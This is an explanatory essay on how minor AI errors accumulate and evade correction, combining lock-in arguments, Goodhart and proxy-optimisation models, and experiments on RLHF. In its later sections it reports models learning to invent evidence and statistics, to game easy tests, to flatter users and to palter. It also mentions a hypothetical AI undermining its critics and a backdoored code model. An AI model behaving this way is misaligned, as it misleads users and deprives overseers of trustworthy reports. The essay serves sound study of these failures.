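Ngo also doubted that institutions were under much pressure to optimise anything. Large technology companies have plenty of cash to spare, governments regulate health care and finance heavily, and voters barely look at the laws that politicians pass. He questioned why a police department would give an AI system enough power to deceive and coerce the public, and thought a system built for one task couldn't do so anyway. Hiding police failures from surveys and journalists would require general reasoning, and a system with that ability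 could probably follow a vague instruction such as "keep people safe" instead of minimising complaints.

Christiano explained that the systems he had in mind were never narrow and might understand the world very well. In his account, people choose between these systems by trial and error, and can judge them only by results they can measure. He added that people could benefit enormously from such systems and still lose influence over the long-term future. Ngo then added a note to his criticism saying that he no longer fully endorsed it, because Christiano had meant something else.

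An AI system could invent the 18 per cent figure without being either narrow or scheming, so this part of the dispute has little bearing on that example. Ngo's description of institutions as slow to react is relevant. A council that pays little attention to complaint figures won't cut the inspection budget because of a false one, but it will also be slow to correct the figure.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more trust in institutions. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to rearrange their work around a new tool. That gives people time to see what goes wrong and respond. They favour policies that build *resilience*, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes, over policies that depend on predicting harm. They don't regard resilience as automatic, and they count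 damage to public information and the free press among the serious risks AI poses even as an ordinary technology. Slow change helps with faults that people can see, but it helps less with unnoticed faults, which have more time to get into the records.

### Known problems that nobody fixes

Suppose the council does find out. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, asks why people who know something is wrong might still fail to change it. His main concern is *lock-in*, a state in which a bad arrangement can no longer be reversed, even by people who see that it is bad. He describes five mechanisms that could lead to lock-in.

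The first is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all changed course but anyone who does so alone loses. Clarke's example is a police chief who sees that software for predicting crime is unfair to people of colour. If the chief gives it up, reported crime in the district may rise and the chief's career may suffer, so the chief keeps it. Shah wasn't sure this is a failure, because people might on reflection prefer lower crime and biased software to higher crime and biased officers. Clarke accepted the point but worried that such uses could become entrenched and set a precedent for more harmful ones.

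Regulatory capture is more familiar. People who profit from a system lobby against rules that would restrain it. Clarke mentions that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the American government in 2019.

People may also be unsure whether anything is wrong. Life may be getting better in many ways, and those who defend the system have statistics to support them. The transport department can show the council a chart of falling complaints, while a passenger can only report that the buses seem worse.

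Dependency means that people can no longer manage without the system. Clarke compares it to dependence on electricity, which society would be unlikely to give up even if someone proved that using it would make the distant future worse. If AI systems did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, governments would probably close medical and law schools to save money, and before long few people would have the skills to take the work back.

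Finally, the AI systems themselves may get in the way of correction. A very general system might try to cut its critics' funding or set them against one another. A limited one could do less. Clarke imagines, for example, an AI police service told to minimise complaints by the end of each day, which might better protect people who don't complain. In a milder case, the system doesn't resist, but the figures look so good that people never try to change anything.

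Shah considers dependency and opposition the main reasons to expect lock-in, and Clarke also uses them to explain how a delay could become permanent. For minor errors, other causes of delay probably matter more. Harm can be serious without being permanent, and a council that takes eight years to restore its inspections may have several accidents in the meantime. A tool that sorts letters can't lobby against a correction, but disagreement, lobbying by people and the fear of acting alone can easily cause a delay that long.

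Clarke looks for these mechanisms in history. Farming may have made life worse for most people for thousands of years, yet farming communities outnumbered and displaced hunter-gatherers, and after a few generations the farmers had lost the skills to go back. In New Zealand, Māori tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars against tribes that had them, so each tribe had good reason to trade with the British, but together they lost control of the country. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 per cent of its land for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Shah found this a surprisingly good fit for Christiano's story. But the settlers had their own aims and fought for them, which makes New Zealand a closer parallel to an AI takeover than to the accumulation of many small errors.

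Climate change is a closer comparison. Each car journey contributes almost nothing to warming, but the effects of all emissions add up, and the damage appears decades later. Clarke observes that scientists didn't agree that humans were causing it until the 1990s, and that even then companies and governments found it costly to act alone.

He calls this history far from decisive and suggests looking for cases in which people fixed the problem even though the mechanisms were present. Examples chosen because people failed can show that failure is possible, but not how often the mechanisms lead to it.

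### Four steps in a correction

Dantzig corrected his diet quickly because he could do everything himself. He saw the vinegar, knew which program had put it there, needed hardly anybody's agreement, and ate something else. In a city, the same correction involves four steps, and different people may have to take each of them:

1. **Noticing.** Someone sees that the buses are getting worse although complaints are falling.
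2. **Attributing.** Someone traces the false figure to the sorting tool and rules out other explanations, such as a mild winter or passengers who have given up writing.
3. **Agreeing.** The department, the council and perhaps the tool's vendor accept the explanation and settle on what to do.
4. **Repairing.** Somebody fixes the tool, corrects the old figures and restores the inspection budget.

Noticing an error and correcting it can be separate steps, and with climate change they were decades apart. People who reply that errors are noticed and corrected tend to treat the two as one event.

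Attribution may become harder as AI systems take over more work. Clarke thinks officials who tamper with figures tend to get caught because outsiders can more or less see how an institution works, and that machine learning systems are harder to see into. Shah disagrees because researchers can look inside a neural network much more easily than inside a brain. If AI systems replace people one at a time, he expects institutions to remain about as easy to understand as they are now. Another commenter pointed out that anyone can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page and compare the answer with what other editors think. It is much harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed a particular post to a particular user.

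People can sometimes skip a step, so correction is less likely to fail than it would be if every step were necessary. The council could replace the complaint figure with a passenger survey without ever learning what had gone wrong with the figure. A department head with enough authority could switch off the sorting tool without anyone else's consent.

Where people do have to take every step, the losses multiply. The *correction rate* is the share of outstanding errors that people find and repair in a given period. In an invented example, a city's records contain 100 errors at the start of a year. People notice 50 of them and trace 30 to their source, the offices concerned agree about 24, and someone repairs 18, so the correction rate is 18 per cent a year. If the offices agreed about every traced error, the rate would rise only to about 23 per cent. If people noticed all 100 errors and the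 other steps went as before, it would double to 36 per cent. A city with excellent procedures for settling disputes may therefore still correct very few errors.

Minor errors are likely to go unnoticed, since by definition few people bother to check for them. Even when someone notices one, the correction may not reach anyone else. A clerk who spots the invented 18 per cent can delete it from her copy of the summary in a few seconds, but she has no particular reason to report it, and the model may well give the same figure to the next person who asks.

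## Models of when small errors cancel, accumulate or reach a ceiling

The total harm from minor errors depends on how much the errors have in common, how often they occur and how long they last. A few simple models, with illustrative numbers, show how these factors combine.

### Averaging many estimates

Suppose a national transport ministry wants to know what percentage of bus passengers are dissatisfied. In each of $n$ towns, an AI model estimates the percentage from passengers' letters, and the ministry averages the estimates. Every estimate has the same *bias* $b$, plus a random error with variance $s^2$. The random errors may be partly shared, especially if the towns use similar models. The *correlation* $r$ measures how closely two towns' random errors move together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

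The ministry's average then has an expected error of $b$ and a variance of

$$s^2\left[\frac{1-r}{n}+r\right].$$

The variance of the sum of the $n$ errors contains $n$ terms of $s^2$, one for each town, and $n(n-1)$ terms of $rs^2$, one for each ordered pair of towns. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the formula. As $n$ grows, $(1-r)/n$ shrinks towards zero, but $r$ does not change.

Take a bias of −2 percentage points and a typical random error of 10 points for a single town:

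| Towns averaged | Typical random error if $r=0$ | Typical random error if $r=0.1$ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | −2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | −2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | −2 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3.2 | −2 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between errors makes ten thousand towns only about as informative as ten independent ones. Finding out how strongly the errors of real models correlate requires experiments.

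A steady bias does less harm if the ministry mainly compares one year with the next, because a figure that is two points too low in both years still gives the right change. The comparison is wrong in a year when the bias changes, perhaps because the towns have just adopted the model or its developer has updated it. Dissatisfaction can then appear to fall by two points when it hasn't changed, and the ministry may well attribute the fall to its own work.

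### Errors that pile up in the files

The transport department's checker catches four of the model's 40 mistakes a week, so the other $a = 36$ enter the files. Suppose readers later correct a fraction $c$ of the mistakes in the files each week, here 2 per cent. At first there are few mistakes to find, so the number of uncorrected mistakes grows. It levels off at 1,800, when readers correct 36 a week, as many as arrive. With these figures, it takes about 34 weeks to reach 900, half that level. In general, the number levels off at $a/c$.

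Now the department doubles its output to 800 summaries but keeps the one checker. She still catches four of the 80 mistakes made each week, so $a$ rises to 76, slightly more than double. If readers still repair 2 per cent of the outstanding mistakes each week, the stock settles at 3,800. But the same readers may have to spread their time over twice as many documents. They are then half as likely to come across each mistake in a given week, so $c$ falls to 1 per cent and the stock settles at 7,600. If repairs take staff time and the staff can't manage more than 36 a week, there is no ceiling, and the stock grows by 40 mistakes a week for as long as this continues.

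Output may also keep growing. If $a$ grows at a rate $g$, the stock tends towards $a/(c+g)$ and then grows at the same rate as $a$. With growth of 1 per cent a week and repairs of 2 per cent, the files hold about 33 weeks' worth of new mistakes. Without growth they would hold 50 weeks' worth. The figure is lower with growth because more of the mistakes are recent, but the number of mistakes rises without limit. The number of records also rises, so if the department keeps all its records and a share $p$ of new ones contain an uncaught mistake, the share of all records that are wrong settles at $pg/(c+g)$, or 3 per cent here. That is less of a problem for someone compiling a statistic from the files than for someone who needs every record to be right.

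Mistakes can also spread before anyone repairs them, as when an official copies the invented 18 per cent into a budget forecast. Suppose each unrepaired mistake leads to $d$ new ones a week. The stock then settles at $a/(c-d)$, provided that $c$ is larger than $d$. With the original 36 mistakes a week and repairs at 2 per cent, copying at 1 per cent doubles the ceiling to 3,600. Copying at 1.9 per cent raises it to 36,000, and at 2 per cent or more there is no ceiling. As with an infection, the stock levels off only if the average mistake produces fewer than one new mistake before someone removes it. Just below that threshold, slightly faster repair or slightly less copying lowers the ceiling a great deal.

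### Fewer errors, but better hidden

Suppose that of every 100 summaries, 8 contain an obvious error and 2 contain a hidden one, and that training on human ratings cuts the obvious errors to 0.8 but raises the hidden ones to 3. Total errors would fall from 10 to 3.8, but the share that are hidden would rise from 20 to 79 per cent.

Training still reduces total harm if a hidden error is less than 7.2 times as harmful as an obvious one. If an obvious error does 1 unit of harm and a hidden error does $h$, the total is $8+2h$ before training and $0.8+3h$ afterwards. If training left the number of hidden errors at 2 instead of raising it to 3, it would reduce total harm whatever the value of $h$.

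The value of $h$ depends partly on the readers. Suppose a reader loses one minute to an error she notices and twenty to one she doesn't, and that readers notice 90 per cent of obvious errors and 10 per cent of hidden ones. Readers then lose an average of 2.9 minutes to an obvious error and 18.1 to a hidden one, so $h$ is about 6.2. Training reduces the time lost over 100 summaries from 59 minutes to 57. If readers notice 95 per cent of obvious errors, $h$ is about 9.3 and training increases the time lost from 52 minutes to 56, because readers who are better at spotting obvious errors gain less from training that removes them.

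Hidden errors also last longer. Suppose readers repair half of the obvious errors each week but only 1 per cent of the hidden ones. Before training, with 400 summaries a week and no checker, the files settle at 64 obvious errors and 800 hidden ones. After training, they settle at about 6 obvious and 1,200 hidden. The model makes 62 per cent fewer errors a week, but the files end up with 40 per cent more. A developer who counts errors in new outputs would correctly report a large improvement.

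### What happens when people push on a proxy

In these models nobody is trying to improve the figures. But when a council rewards depots for low complaints, or a developer trains a model towards high ratings, some of the effort improves the proxy without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give a simple model for each of their four kinds of Goodhart effect. They write $G$ for the goal and $M$ for the metric, and a regulator keeps only the options where $M$ is above some threshold.

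In the regressional kind, $M$ is $G$ plus random noise, so the options with the highest scores tend to be both good and lucky. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If the goal and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a depot that scores ten points above average is only about five points better than average. Every inexact metric has this effect, but it is the easiest kind to allow for, because a council that knows how noisy its figures are can discount them in advance.

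The extremal kind is harder to anticipate. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. Similarly, a fall in bus complaints from 500 to 450 may well mean better buses, but a fall to 5 more likely means passengers have stopped complaining.

In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between a metric and its goal. Bad buses prompt passengers to send letters, which are counted as complaints, so a tool that discards letters lowers the count without improving the buses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes an example in RLHF. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

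The adversarial kind requires someone with different aims, such as a bus contractor who earns a bonus for few complaints and picks the sorting tool that drops the most letters. *Scaling Laws* considers its models too weak to manipulate a proxy in this way and warns that its results might not hold for stronger ones. The regressional and causal kinds are enough to produce minor errors that fool raters.

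### Optimising part of what people want

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when pursuing an incomplete proxy is bound to have bad results. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and would like more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of another. People can describe only some of the attributes to a robot, which then increases those as much as it can.

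Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The value of the whole is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers use those two as the proxy. Suppose the scores start at 3 for revenue and engagement and 6 for diversity and well-being, and that no score can fall below zero. If the system treats the two members of each pair alike, it passes through these states:

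| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6.8 | 1.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the true value rises at first and then falls below its starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in their example whichever pair of attributes they put in the proxy.

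They prove that if the robot's work settles down to a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If diversity were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little further and use the freed resources to raise revenue, so its work would not have settled. They also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

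A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), an essay by Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas, objects that the most natural reading of the model leaves no room for efficiency gains. Someone who sleeps on the floor for no reason can move to the bed and be better off in every respect. Similarly, a better timetable might both shorten waits and save fuel. An institution with a lot of waste to remove can improve its proxy for a long time before it has to sacrifice anything.

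Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that the conditions for unlimited loss are both too weak and too strong. They are too weak because they guarantee harm only if some omitted attribute can fall low enough, which it may not be able to do. In his example, people care equally about happiness and beauty, but a robot maximises happiness alone, raising it to about 4.25 while beauty falls to zero. The total rises if both started at 2 and falls if both started at 3. The conditions are too strong because they exclude every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail in those cases too.

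Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. Some omitted feature must be above its minimum today, and every possible state in which it falls to that minimum must be worse than today. A city meets this condition if it wouldn't accept an end to all safety inspections, however few people complained. Reducing complaints as far as possible would then leave the city worse off than doing nothing. Neth notes that this result is about the long run and doesn't show how soon the harm begins. A council that makes a few cuts to inspections and then stops may never come near that harm.

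He also shows how to calculate the value of better measurement. The best possible total in his example is about 6.64, reached when happiness and beauty are equal. Maximising happiness alone gives 4.25, so finding out what people really value and pursuing that instead is worth up to about 2.4 units. For the bus council, better measurement might mean a yearly survey of passengers who never write letters.

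### Changing the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a case where people can change the proxy while the robot works. At each check, they look at the state of the world and tell the robot to work on whatever now matters most at the margin. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are scarce at first, so the proxy should include them. Once all four scores reach 5, no attribute deserves priority, and after that the designers should stop or switch to diversity and well-being.

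The two researchers prove that this method improves things at every step if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If people can also hold the other attributes steady while the robot trades the most valuable attribute against the least valuable, the method reaches the best possible state. If the robot might waste something, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

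This is a mathematical version of the reply that people notice and correct errors. Based on the table, being slightly late seems to do little harm. The total is half a point below its peak if designers check when revenue and engagement have reached 6, but it is already below its starting value if they wait until 6.8.

But the proof assumes that people can see the whole state of the world at every check, including the attributes the proxy leaves out. Neth points out that people who could measure every feature, and how much each one matters, would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a more modest policy, in which people stop optimising when they sense things are getting worse. Even this is difficult when the damage is slow, or when something unrelated, such as a flood, makes things worse at the same time.

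### Small errors and rare large ones

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy fails because it leaves out something people want. Kwa and Thomas study a proxy that covers everything people want but measures it with error. They write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is an error independent of it, and they treat optimisation as selecting cases with a very high score. The outcome depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. They become rare very quickly in a *light-tailed* distribution, such as people's heights, and more slowly in a *heavy-tailed* one, such as personal wealth.

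Picking higher scores keeps yielding more true value if the errors are light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rarer than in an exponential distribution, though the true value is less than the scores indicate. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the tail of true value is lighter by a wide enough margin, the average true value of the selected cases eventually falls back to the average for all cases. Kwa and Thomas call this catastrophic, but as long as the errors are independent of the true value, the selected cases are on average no worse than random ones.

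Suppose the quality of summaries follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and one summary in a thousand mistakenly gets ten extra points. With perfect scoring, the top-scoring summary out of 10,000 would be nearly 4 points above average in quality. With the mistakes, it will be one of the ten or so summaries that got extra points, and typically only about 1.5 points above average in quality. If still larger mistakes turn up as more summaries are compared, even that advantage can disappear.

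This result implies that errors are safe if they are all minor, because an error with a fixed maximum has a light tail. This fits Wentworth's limit of $2\epsilon$. So the heavy-tail result gives little support to the argument that minor errors add up to serious harm, unless the errors compound. The sum of many small independent errors still has a light tail. But if each office that reuses a figure changes it by a random percentage, the changes multiply, and their product tends towards a heavy-tailed distribution as the number of offices grows. The effect is slight if there are only a few offices or the percentages are very small.

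Another commenter on the essay observed that averaging enough independent evaluations would smooth out heavy tails, but doubted that ratings from many people would be independent. This remedy therefore also fails when $r$ is high.

Kwa and Thomas admit that their assumptions don't hold in practice. Training does more than pick high scorers from a pool, and ambitious plans may vary more in value and also be harder to judge, which would link error to value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, in which pushing the metric too far is useless, from a strong law, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that which law applies can depend on how the error and the goal are linked.

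In the first model, the metric is the goal plus an error, both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error. As selection on the metric gets stricter, the correlation between metric and goal among the selected cases falls towards zero, but the goal keeps improving. If the goal has a variance of 4, the error has a variance of 1 and the two are independent, each extra point on the metric brings an average gain of about four-fifths of a point in the goal. Under this model, a council that found almost no correlation between complaints and service among its ten best depots would have no reason to be alarmed.

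In the paper's other example, the errors are heavy-tailed, and the largest ones tend to occur where the goal is low. Choosing the options that score highest on the metric then drives the goal to its minimum. Something similar could happen with summaries if the emptiest ones also had the most inflated ratings.

Developers usually penalize a model for moving far from its starting point, which gives some protection against extreme outputs. But Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a 2024 result by Kwa and colleagues showing that this protection can fail when the errors in the reward have heavy tails. In that case, there is always a possible version of the model with a very high score, a small penalty and a low true reward. The result does not establish whether ordinary training would find that version.

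### What holds proxy failure back

Real institutions rarely optimize a measure to its limit. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) compare proxy failure in brains, companies and animals, and ask what restrains it. Their first example is from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid residents for dead rats and later for rats' tails. People soon saw live rats without tails in the city, and some residents were breeding rats for the payments. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their rats.

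According to John and colleagues, pressure towards failure arises when rewards or survival depend on a proxy and there are ways to raise the proxy without serving the goal. This pressure doesn't always lead to failure, and it can arise without anyone intending it. For example, some male fish have evolved pigments that take fewer resources to make and imitate the red colouring females look for in a healthy mate.

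The most powerful restraint on a proxy is selection on whoever uses it. Suppose a company rewards its sales staff for the number of calls they make, and the staff keep every call too short to sell anything. Revenue falls, and the managers have to change the measure or the company will go bankrupt. Natural selection likewise eliminates birds whose ornaments become too heavy. John and colleagues call it a *proxy cascade* when a hard limit at the top restrains the measures at every level below.

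A cascade protects only what its top level depends on. A company can fail in the market for losing money, but not necessarily for polluting a river. A false complaint figure won't bankrupt a city council, and voters will punish the council only if they notice problems with the buses and blame it for them. Hanson's and Ngo's confidence in existing institutions is therefore more plausible for companies that sell things customers can judge than for public bodies that have no competitors.

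Distortion can also be limited by choosing measures that are hard to fake because they have a direct causal link to what they stand for. A satellite record of when buses arrive is closer to this than a count of letters. Economists have also repeatedly found that the easier a measure is to distort, the weaker the reward for it should be, and John and colleagues say this is why so many companies pay fixed wages.

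Bad proxies can survive long after people recognise that they are bad. When Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation, other universities didn't follow, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it dropped the policy. Sometimes a poor measure survives because a better one costs too much. Yet medicines became far safer than when people sold arsenic as a cure, even though drug companies spent much of the twentieth century finding ways around rules while regulators wrote new ones.

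John and colleagues have no formal model of how these pressures balance, and they say it is unclear what one would look like. Their comparison shows where to expect correction, but it can't give a value for $c$.

### The numbers that real data would have to supply

To apply these models to an actual city or company, researchers would need at least the following quantities.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What depends on it |
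|---|---|---|
| Bias $b$ and correlation $r$ | Compare several models' outputs with the original documents | Whether errors cancel in a total |
| New uncaught errors $a$ and their growth $g$ | Recheck a random sample of new outputs every month | How fast errors enter the records |
| Correction rate $c$ and copying rate $d$ | Follow known errors to see how long they last and who repeats them | Whether the stock has a ceiling |
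| Obvious and hidden errors before and after training, and relative harm $h$ | Give experts the full evidence for outputs that raters judged quickly | Whether training is a net gain |
| Frequency of very large scoring errors | Study the highest-scoring outputs closely | Whether choosing higher scores still helps |
| What the proxy omits, and how fast it declines | Run independent surveys and inspections | Whether people can change the proxy in time |

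Several of these models require an estimate of how many errors remain undetected. One way to get it is to have two teams check the same documents separately. If one team finds 30 errors, the other finds 20, and 10 are on both lists, the second team has found a third of the first team's errors. If it has also found a third of all errors, there are about 60 in total, including about 20 that neither team found. This works only if the teams miss errors independently. If the same plausible details fool both teams, the true total is higher than 60.

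## Experiments on whether training makes errors harder for people to catch

Researchers can measure how much harder training makes errors to catch, rather than assuming a rate as in the models above. They need tasks with known answers, versions of an AI model from before and after training, and people who judge the work of both versions without knowing which one produced it.

### Judging a model before and after training

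Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this for reading and programming. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about long passages. The model picked one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. Three to five people with no time limit had already worked out which answer was right. The programming problems came from APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

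The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters each. Llama-2-7B answered the reading questions, and DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote the programs. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on human judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick a winner. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, they saw that raters usually wrote two or three simple tests and trusted the result, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the collection.

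They then hired 35 readers, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or students, and ten students who had experience programming in Python. The readers had three minutes for each question, while the programmers had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
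|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed in any of the three cases, so approval rose without a matching gain in accuracy. The last column covers only questions that both copies got wrong, so the increase there can't come from the trained model failing on different questions. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

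Between 71 and 90 per cent of raters, depending on the task, made more mistakes with the trained model, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people. The raters don't seem to have become lazier either. Readers used their full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer with the trained one, 558 seconds against 540.

The time limit matters a lot, though. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. A reader with only three minutes has to rely on the model's argument. The hurried rater with the forty-page bus report is in a similar position, but a city official with a week to read it might do much better.

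The programming result also depends on the two easy tests being a fair substitute for human raters, since a model rewarded for passing easy tests can be expected to learn to pass them. In their favour, the tests' results correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, which is almost as high as the correlation between two raters' verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and raters' verdicts (0.49).

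Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Those models gave more right answers, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, since the training method was otherwise the same.

### How the errors changed

Both copies of the reading model made up evidence. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer, but after training it was more persuasive. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with invented estimates of how much national economies would gain, and a rater agreed because of the statistics. The invented 18 per cent in the bus summary would persuade a rater in the same way.

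The arguments also became more consistent. The untrained copy might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which exposed the error. The trained copy defended its wrong answer throughout, sometimes quoting real sentences from the passage out of context, so even a rater who checked the quotation would find it there.

In programming, the raters tended to look first for familiar errors, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these. Its incorrect programs were also harder to follow, with fewer small named functions, so the raters relied more on their own tests. In one case, a developer who followed the rater's verdict would have kept the worse of two programs for the same problem. The trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 per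 cent, but its clearer layout made the fault easy to find.

Wen and colleagues tried to catch such errors with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing on their trained model. Earlier researchers had used a less refined version on a model deliberately built to write faulty code when it met a trigger, and that probe separated faulty programs from sound ones almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues had not set out to make a misleading model, and whatever the probe detects in a deliberately built one may be absent from theirs.

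### What raters reward

Other experiments help to explain why ratings favour such errors. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer.

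Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors that raters would prefer a response. But the effect was mild, since no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised it.

The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that corrected the user with well-written answers that agreed. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

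This was a severe test, because each agreeable answer was the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts by a model instructed to agree. Ordinary optimisation had mixed results. When Sharma and colleagues had the reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise arguments that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes about who had written a poem. It was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so ratings can't be the only cause.

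*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analyzes three sets of preference data, taking into account whether the user was right. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Raters' bias may therefore be strong on some subjects and absent on others. This weakens the premise that errors lean one way everywhere, though an institution working on an affected subject could still get a biased figure.

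Raters also respond to tone. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different styles. Hired raters looked for errors in the outputs, with instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers then carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. After they set aside refusals to answer, the results for factual errors were as follows:

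| Style | Hired raters found an error in | The researchers found an error in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of outputs | 12.5% of outputs |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive texts had the most factual errors, but the hired raters reported the fewest in them. Cautious texts were shorter and so had fewer facts to get wrong, but this can't explain why raters missed so much more in the assertive ones. Pay may partly explain why raters missed errors in general. They got 60 pence per pair of outputs and typically earned more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for several kinds of error.

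The researchers' own figures are less precise than they look, because each rate in the right-hand column is based on roughly 6 to 14 faulty outputs. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error, or about 60 in each of the five styles they tried, and they knew what they were looking for.

A separate group of raters gave each text an overall score, and these scores correlated strongly with assertiveness (0.68). Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which had been trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways. A model from Cohere sounded relatively humble at the same level of quality, so better answers don't have to sound more confident.

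### Training a model to please its users

A model can also learn directly from people it advises. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an AI shop assistant in *Machine Bullshit*, titled after Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. In each scenario, a customer wants a product with a certain feature. The assistant's information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it lacks it, or doesn't mention it.

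Training Llama-3-8B for customer satisfaction made it more likely to claim that a product had a feature, whether or not the claim was true. The share of answers making this claim rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent when the information didn't mention the feature, from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent when the product lacked it, and from 87.5 to 97.8 per cent when the product had it.

The three kinds of scenario were equally common, so it is possible to calculate how often the assistant's information supported its claims that a product had the feature. This share fell from about 73 per cent before training to about 39 per cent afterwards. Over the same period, the share of answers that got the top satisfaction score rose by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent.

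The model hadn't simply become confused about the products. To check this, Liang and colleagues defined a Bullshit Index,

$$\text{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|,$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to a statement when it answers a multiple-choice question, $y$ is 1 if it asserts the statement to the customer and 0 if it denies it, and $r$ is the correlation between them. An index near 0 means that the model's claims follow its own estimates, or systematically reverse them, and an index near 1 means that the two are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. Multiple-choice probabilities are only a rough guide to what a model represents internally, but the result fits a model that still distinguished true from false and had stopped reporting the difference.

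The harm also shifted towards subtler statements. *Paltering* means misleading people with statements that are literally true, as when a fund's adviser mentions its past returns but omits its risks. Liang and colleagues compared answers with the choices evaluators then made, and found that the loss associated with paltering nearly doubled after training, while the loss associated with unsupported claims hardly changed. Checking only for false sentences would therefore miss the kind of error that had become most harmful.

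The shop setting encouraged misleading answers unusually strongly, because "yes" was always the most pleasing answer about the cheapest product. Across a more varied set of 2,400 scenarios, misleading language became only about 8 to 10 per cent more frequent. These figures are rough because an AI judge counted the misleading language, and people who labelled the same kinds of language often disagreed with each other.

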